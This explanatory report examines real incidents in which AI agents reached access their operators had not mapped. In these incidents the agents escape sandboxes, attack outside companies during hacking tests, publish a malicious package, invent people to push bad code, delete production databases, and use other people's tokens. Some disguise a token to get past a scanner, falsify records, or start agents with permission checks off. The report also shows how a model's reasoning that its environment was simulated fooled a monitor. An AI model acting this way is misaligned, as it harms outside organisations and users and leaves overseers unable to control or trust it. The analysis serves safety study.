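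It is unclear how much the cooperation helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have, but they also describe duplicated work, conflicts and agents that ignored requests to wait. The agents never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to make cheating on ExploitGym look legitimate.

The agents could have received full marks without achieving this. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

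Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Some also hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running their test targets, but found no evidence of this. The agents very quickly discovered what they could reach, but they badly misunderstood the test they were taking. D(t) measures only what agents discover they can reach, but an agent with a false idea of what it needs may explore much further than one that understands its situation.

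### Missing safeguards

This case may not generalize, because OpenAI had turned off many of its safeguards. It wanted to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, the system prompts it uses to keep its public products within bounds, or the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. Codex customers normally have the filters and system prompts, and OpenAI recommends that they use the reviewer too.

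In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production harnesses and system prompts of Codex and ChatGPT could each cut models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of the baseline. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

This is less reassuring about a very large group of agents than about a single agent. If the number of participants had fallen in the same proportion, fewer than seven agents would have joined the attack instead of about 700. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, but one agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files.

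The comparison also measures what agents tend to do, not what they can reach. Codex's system prompt wouldn't have removed the package server's internet connection or corrected the permissions on Hugging Face's shared account. The missing safeguards and the hacking tasks also don't fully explain what happened, because agents had already used the package server to get around obstacles during ordinary training tasks in May.

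OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The alert would have come at most about 52 hours after the first internet access, compared with the actual delay of 11.5 days. But OpenAI has improved its monitors since the incident, knowing what kind of behaviour they should have caught, so they may do less well with behaviour nobody has seen before.

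Faster alerts would have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, when the run continued even after they had confirmed that the agents were using the server to reach other machines. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

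The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. It made errors that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since it was one of the models involved in the attack. Agents had also falsified some of the records, apparently only as small tests.

The broad picture of the agents' behaviour is probably sound despite this. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages from the board and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The exact times of the agents' actions are less certain, because the transcripts didn't record them and the investigators had to reconstruct them.

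The investigation provides much less evidence about the operator's side of the comparison. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for what its staff noticed in May and June and why they let the run continue.

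## Internet access that evaluators did not know was open

OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown software flaw to get online before they reached Hugging Face. Several Claude models that Anthropic tested in 2026 could get online without exploiting a flaw, because the test environments Irregular had built were supposed to be offline but had a working internet connection.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In each run the model worked alone, without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in Anthropic's public products.

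### Four break-ins from one company's tests

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times. Between attempts, it got onto the internet and gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, where it collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

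In four runs of another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and found a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company's website and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when the site no longer responded.

An unreleased research model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 possible replacements and broke into one company's system. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped on its own.

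Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of its fictional target regularly installed a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems, all probably run by security companies that scan new uploads, installed it. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the database of the company running the scanner.

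Three of the four models had hit an obstacle before they went outside the test environment, as in the training logs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mythos 5 had not, and Anthropic thinks the model's plan may have been the intended solution, though presumably only against a simulated registry.

The models also got online in different ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, while Mythos 5 gained one using credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model and Opus 4.6 went through other machines in the exercise that were online. If Irregular or Anthropic had tried to load a web page from the agent's own machine, they would have found Opus 4.7's connection but could have missed the others. OpenAI's package server was a similar indirect path.

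### Hours of exploring and months without detection

The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 was on the internet by action 30 of 1,881, about 10 to 35 minutes after it started if its actions were evenly spaced. The operator took much longer to notice that it had internet access.

| Incident | When the model acted | When Anthropic noticed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
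| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest runs in the other three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Research model | Probably June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks |

The June date is an inference from the research model's written reasoning, which mentions that month as the current date.

These delays are weak evidence of how long a search takes, because nobody was searching for most of that time. OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, after delays of up to 16 weeks.

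Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected by those incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's website that other test agents had probably left behind, so several agents may have broken in before anyone responsible for the site knew.

Only PyPI reacted quickly. Its security systems removed the malicious package in under an hour. PyPI has to assume that strangers will upload malicious packages, whereas Anthropic assumed that its partner's environments were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had ended.

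### Why the first review missed a case

Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found other runs with internet access that the search had missed, including the January incident.

Anthropic's choice of which runs to examine seems somewhat circular. It depended partly on which runs Anthropic thought could have reached the internet, and its knowledge of that had just proved unreliable.

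The next review was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts from training, cyber tests and many other evaluations. A scan for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The review found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This design is better because it starts from what the agents reached rather than what the operator thought they could reach, but it still depends on a model to recognise an attack.

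Harmful runs were also rare. The July review found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one harmful run, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the problems usually started hundreds of turns in.

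Irregular explains that logs from hacking tests are full of expected attacks. Ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them, so a single attack on the wrong target is easy to overlook.

But the internet connection was presumably open in every run of the affected exercises, so open access must have been much more common than misuse. A check for outside connections would probably have found the problem long before a check for attacks did.

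### Who knew about the connection

Someone may have known the internet access was open. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration caused by a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about it. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* gives a somewhat different account, in which the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic and the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures.

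Irregular describes the access as unintentional. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. Perhaps some of its staff knew that certain environments were online but didn't know that the customer's prompt described them as offline.

If Axios's source is right, one company had a record of the connection and the other did not, much as different teams at OpenAI knew different things about the package server. Anthropic was relying on a record that someone else kept. Either way, a connection test before each run would have shown that the internet was reachable.

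The matching company name was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names don't belong to anyone, but it missed an obscure website. Checking once isn't enough, because a real company can register a matching domain after the test environment is built.

### The same website at other laboratories

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that the same problem had occurred with its models. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them used a basic weakness to break into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. OpenAI doesn't date the run, so it is unknown how long the problem took to detect.

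Meta made a similar disclosure on 6 August. It said, in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), that a model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, much as other companies' models had. The model had internet access because of a mistake by Meta's testing partner, according to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, although ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that it had accessed the internet "on its own".

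Irregular says that these later disclosures all concern the same issue, a single test scenario with an unlucky name. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, with three laboratories using one vendor. That seems right, so the OpenAI and Meta cases add less evidence than they appear to, because all three laboratories trusted the same environment rather than independently failing to map three different ones.

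OpenAI learned of a break-in by its own model only after it disclosed a different one, involving Hugging Face. That disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted OpenAI.

### Finding a connection without understanding it

D(t) counts an internet connection as discovered as soon as an agent finds it, even though the agent can use it for hours and still be wrong about where it leads.

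Anthropic made this more likely by stating in its prompts that there was no internet access. The models relied on that false statement when interpreting what they found. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment differs from what its builder thought.

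Mythos 5 came close to working out that its internet access was real. Early in the run it noticed that PyPI's protection against bots looked real, and reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged after all. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the sites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof of staging, although almost any working computer would have shown the same date.

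To check how clear the evidence was, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

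The model's understanding also got worse as it explored. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

The research model investigated much more extensively, using about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Some of its evidence supported that conclusion, such as implausibly fast replies. But fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the original model during the run.

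Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but concluded that it had permission to attack, because it could reach the website from the exercise and the name matched. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

When a model mistakes a real environment for a simulation, its reasoning can also hide an attack from operators, who often read that reasoning to learn what the model is doing. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

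Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and the cyber filters on its public models would have stopped all three incidents it tested. However, those filters flag the exercise itself within the first few thousand tokens, so they can't distinguish a permitted attack from a mistaken one.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also used resampling experiments to test what would have stopped the models. In such an experiment, researchers take a transcript up to some point, change part of it and let the model continue from there many times. Comparing the results with and without the change shows how much it affected the model's behavior.

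| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted just as often (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued with the original upload, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated way to do it |
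| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the website in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the website forbidding access | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
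| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never acted |
| Research model | Nothing, from the point where it had recognised a real company | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | Always stopped |

Stronger evidence about its environment changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, until the evidence was impossible to explain away. Opus 4.7 responded to information about what it was permitted to do, but not about whether the company was real, which makes sense if it already knew that it was.

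The scope reminders suggest that the models became harder to stop as they worked. An instruction that stopped Mythos 5 nine times out of ten lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's work. In runs of well over a thousand actions, a sentence at the start of the prompt might have little effect by the end.

The research model's decision to stop now looks lucky. If every ten further actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the attack would have had an even chance of ending within about 120 more actions. But the chances may not be independent, in which case the model could have continued for much longer.

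When Anthropic's researchers added a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the same model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Once the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. Providing the command early would probably have prevented this incident, and perhaps the one in January, where Opus 4.6 kept asking for an exit that didn't work.

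Replays can show only so much. Each one includes everything the model had already done, so the model may continue an attack it wouldn't have started. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results and couldn't check all of them by hand. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Simulating the exercise from the start

Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, which has no permitted solution, does not build on an old transcript. In the simulation, Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Severe harm included planting malicious software, faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

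The newer models are a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but not on all the models before it. Opus 4.6 caused severe harm in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22% and Sonnet 4.6 in 27%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. So Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model, and there is no steady trend towards better behaviour in this test.

Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. It had trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only when it accepted that they were impossible. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake.

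A related test used ordinary programming work instead of hacking. The agent couldn't finish its task without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models did better than the older ones in this test, which is also closer to what most operators use agents for.

An automated auditor ran the capture-the-flag scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The models also did severe harm only after correctly deciding that the situation was at least partly fake. That isn't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 and the research model couldn't reliably recognise real companies.

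### Anthropic's two explanations

On 30 July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed their instructions, arguably with good reason. It also noted that the most recent model was the one that stopped, which might mean that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two problems with the models. The September assessment calls the model problems biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also concedes that it relied on Claude's own statements to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

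The later explanation is much better supported. The fresh copies show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, and the replays show that admitting the target might be real didn't stop it. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal activity also weakly support this explanation. The replays weaken the hopeful comparison in July too, because the research model usually carried on.

The operational failure is still just as important. Anthropic still thinks that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Outside experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* call the incidents preventable human errors, although most of these experts work for companies that sell security. The models could reach real companies because the connection was open, and their reasoning explains why finding those companies led to an attack.

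Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself. It agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend, so that METR could investigate independently. METR had not published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

METR has published two related pieces. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In the other piece, METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

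### AISI's deliberate internet access

Before its July 2026 incident, AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its inventory was therefore correct about internet access, which Anthropic had got wrong.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

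Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Irregular's rate of one in 10,000 is much lower, but it covers many models and exercises, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They do show that an average rate is a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave on a particular task.

Some of AISI's prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed.

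The agents knew which simulated networks they could attack, and AISI had named several systems as off limits. But OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they could do on the internet. AISI had listed the internet access but not its purpose. Downloading a tool and deceiving a stranger both used the same connection, so a list of connections couldn't have distinguished between them.

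The agents also expanded what other agents could access. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had exposed. AISI could not have inventoried that credential before the test because it did not exist yet.

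AISI noticed within about three days, much sooner than Anthropic had. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, and an agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

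*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, identifies three conditions common to the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. Only AISI had knowingly provided that path. The AISI case suggests that listing a connection does little to prevent misuse if nobody is watching how agents use it.

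In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Both found it the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from training or from the newer models recognising that they were being evaluated.

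The disagreement is hard to settle because a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. If it thinks the people and companies it encounters aren't real, it may become less careful, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it mistook the real internet for part of the exercise.

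## Agents at work inside companies

Most operators ask agents to fix code, run experiments or look something up, and never run a hacking test. Agents sometimes find access they weren't meant to have during these everyday tasks too, usually after something has blocked them, as in the training logs.

In other cases, an agent does damage with access that its operator had plainly given it. These cases also make the news, but they are much weaker evidence about whether agents map an environment faster than operators do, because the operator already knew about the access.

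### The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using the model, OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. This test measured research skill rather than hacking.

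The model devised a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it looked for a weakness, found one after an hour and posted its entry.

Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so the sandbox may have looked secure partly because no agent had tried long enough to get out.

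OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. A public entry in a popular contest is easy to notice, but OpenAI doesn't explain how or how soon it noticed this one.

In another session, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, so the model disguised the token. It told its user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

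After incidents like these, OpenAI paused use of the model, trained it further and added monitoring. It then replayed some of the earlier work to test the changes. In one case that the new monitoring missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, but couldn't get in. OpenAI rated this as low severity, which seems fair, but D(t) grows through this kind of exploration during ordinary work.

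### The token at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the live database, and it seemed that PocketOS's recent backups were lost with it.

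PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete data, and that they would never have stored it if they had known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token had the widest scope Railway offers.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Railway's agreement on what the token could do, and on how easily a customer could miss this, is good evidence because they have opposite interests in assigning blame.

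A narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit someone to a particular workspace or project, but apparently don't restrict what they can do there. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token for that project would probably still have allowed someone to delete the service's data.

PocketOS could therefore have listed this token in its inventory, with the right location and purpose, and still have been wrong about what an agent could do with it. The agent apparently didn't know either. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past reasoning is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened. The agent had mapped the environment no better than PocketOS had, but it tried something nobody at the company had tried.

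heise online's *AI agent deletes data* gives nine seconds as the length of the whole incident. But Crane uses that figure for the deletion alone, and doesn't say how long the agent spent looking for the token.

PocketOS learned of the deletion almost immediately, and Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Recovery was much slower. *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing data from payment records, calendars and emails.

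Railway then recovered the data, according to a 27 April announcement by Crane that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS was therefore also mistaken about what it had lost, for up to three days.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers now have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion requested by software, as they already did for deletions made on its website. This makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, but it doesn't make a stray token harder to find.

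### Borrowed credentials at Anthropic

Anthropic had given some warning about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it reported in the system card that the model had sometimes acquired login tokens irresponsibly while employees were using it.

In one case, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched and found a token that somebody had misplaced on an internal system, instead of asking the user to log in. It used the token despite being aware that the token belonged to another person.

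In another case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to question a Slack bot from its user's account in a public channel. This case is harder to classify because Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer. Those permissions covered the token, but presumably nobody had expected the model to post messages in its user's name.

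Anthropic mentions no damage from either case. It learned of them by asking employees several times to report surprising behaviour. These requests and informal feedback produced hundreds of observations. If nobody had asked, the GitHub case might have passed for a colleague's ordinary code change.

Anthropic found that better prompting could fix some of this behaviour in coding work, and changed Claude Code accordingly. PocketOS was using a different harness, and the explicit safety instructions in its own project rules didn't help. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.6 less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, but a lower average rate still leaves an operator at risk if the agent can reach a powerful token.

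*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a later case, in which a coding assistant couldn't find its settings file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep secrets, and leaked live passwords. The agent had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, so its operator apparently didn't stop it after the first. This case is weaker evidence than the others because it seems to rely on the agent's own admission, and a security vendor, NordLayer, appears to have some connection with the story.

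### Damage with access the operator had given

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes.

The agent was building software for Lemkin, and nothing in the account suggests that it had to search for a credential. The platform let it change the live database during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this should never have been possible, and the company introduced automatic separation between development and live databases.

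A longer inventory wouldn't have helped Lemkin much, since he and the agent were working on the database itself. If he made a mapping error, it was treating the freeze as a limit on what the agent could do, when it was evidently only an instruction. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a more recent case of this kind. Someone had given an agent access to a production server, and the agent reportedly wiped a finished season.

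Agents can also misuse tools by ignoring visible warnings, without discovering anything hidden. During internal work at Anthropic, Opus 4.6 used a feature of a company tool in a way the tool clearly didn't support. To do so, it turned on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for any other purpose would be fired.

### How long each side took

| Case | What the agent found | Time the agent took | How the operator learned | Time the operator took |
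|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | A weakness in its sandbox | An hour | Not published; the post was public | "Quickly" |
| PocketOS | A token with unexpected powers | Not published | The database was gone | Under ten minutes |
| Opus 4.6 and GitHub | Another person's misplaced token | Not published | Reports from pilot use | Not published |
| Opus 4.6 and Slack | Its user's token | Not published | Reports from pilot use | Not published |

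None of these cases has figures for both how fast the agent discovered its environment and how fast the operator could map it. Even the ten minutes at PocketOS is only a detection delay. PocketOS could have checked what the token allowed at any time after creating it, but apparently had no reason to.

The order of events is clearer than the timing. At PocketOS, the agent used the token's unexpected permissions before anyone at the company knew the token had them. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the weakness in its sandbox, or it would have fixed it. The owner of the misplaced GitHub token probably didn't know where it was. In each case the agent found or used the access first, but if the operator had found the access first and removed it, there would probably be no incident to report.

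### Rates from developers' own use

Monitoring a whole company's use of agents avoids some of this problem, because it includes tasks that went well. Anthropic has published rates of unwanted behaviour for several models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that its monitors caught such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the same upper limit it gave for Opus 5.

Both models have the same upper limit of 0.01%, but one model's true rate could still be ten times the other's. At a large company whose agents produced a million completions a month, a rate near that limit would mean about 100 incidents a month.

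Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These agents could presumably act without the approvals their operator was counting on, so it widened R for them.

In one example, a filter wrongly blocked a code change by Opus 5, and the model ran the filter itself to find out what was triggering it. In another, Opus 5 tried to reach the web from its sandbox using a method similar to one Mythos Preview had used in training, but this sandbox didn't have the same weakness. Opus 5 also fetched a web page with a tool it had been instructed not to use for that purpose, and didn't tell the user.

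After a service accidentally logged it out, an early version of Opus 5 tried common passwords and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. This is the clearest discovery of hidden access among the examples, but it happened during an evaluation. Anthropic includes some evaluations in the traffic it monitors, so the published rate doesn't cover only office work.

Most of the other examples involve a restriction the model already knew about, so the rate at which agents use access their operator has overlooked could be well below the published limit. It could also be higher than the monitors detect, because an agent that logs in with a valid token may look much like an employee doing the same job.

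OpenAI gives no comparable rate for its long-running model. It describes what the model did in several sessions but doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a rate themselves.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR has tried to collect cases from several companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, and has continued to add to the list.

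METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did some of both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

That last result is encouraging, but it's hard to interpret because of how METR found the incidents. An agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe incidents.

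The sources are also uneven. METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came anonymously from companies. At most 26 incidents can therefore be from agents at work, and METR believes that most of the public ones happened during real use.

All 24 public incidents in METR's catalogue come from two developers. Of these, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and the other three are from a single OpenAI post. The PocketOS and Replit incidents are not included, perhaps because METR looks for agents that knowingly overstepped, and the PocketOS agent may have guessed wrong.

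According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk assessment also gave METR access to internal models at Google and Meta. No public incident in the catalogue comes from either company. This may be because Anthropic publishes long documents about its models' failures, which is a simpler explanation than better behaviour by Google's and Meta's agents. An operator who chose a model by counting incidents would penalise the developer that disclosed the most.

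METR's main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR also said that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond what agents had shown they could do. It hasn't reported finding such a deployment. If one did occur, the operator's inventory would lack some of the agents as well as some of their access.

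### What goes unreported

Case reports show that agents doing ordinary work sometimes find and use access their operators had overlooked, but they can't show how often this happens. Suppose agents at many companies use a leftover credential in 1,000 tasks. In 990 of them, the task gets done and nobody checks how. The other ten cause damage, and two of those reach the press. A reader who knew only about those two would greatly underestimate how common the behaviour is and overestimate how often it does harm.

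Anthropic's GitHub case would normally be one of the 990. A user who asks for a code change and gets it has little reason to check whose token the agent used. Only a minority of companies ask their staff to report odd behaviour, and even fewer publish the reports.

Larger collections of incidents don't show how often agents discover things their operators haven't mapped. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period, so the count can't be converted into a rate. Damage is also a poor measure of discovery. A count of damage would include Replit's deletion, where the agent found nothing hidden, but miss an agent that borrowed a token and broke nothing.

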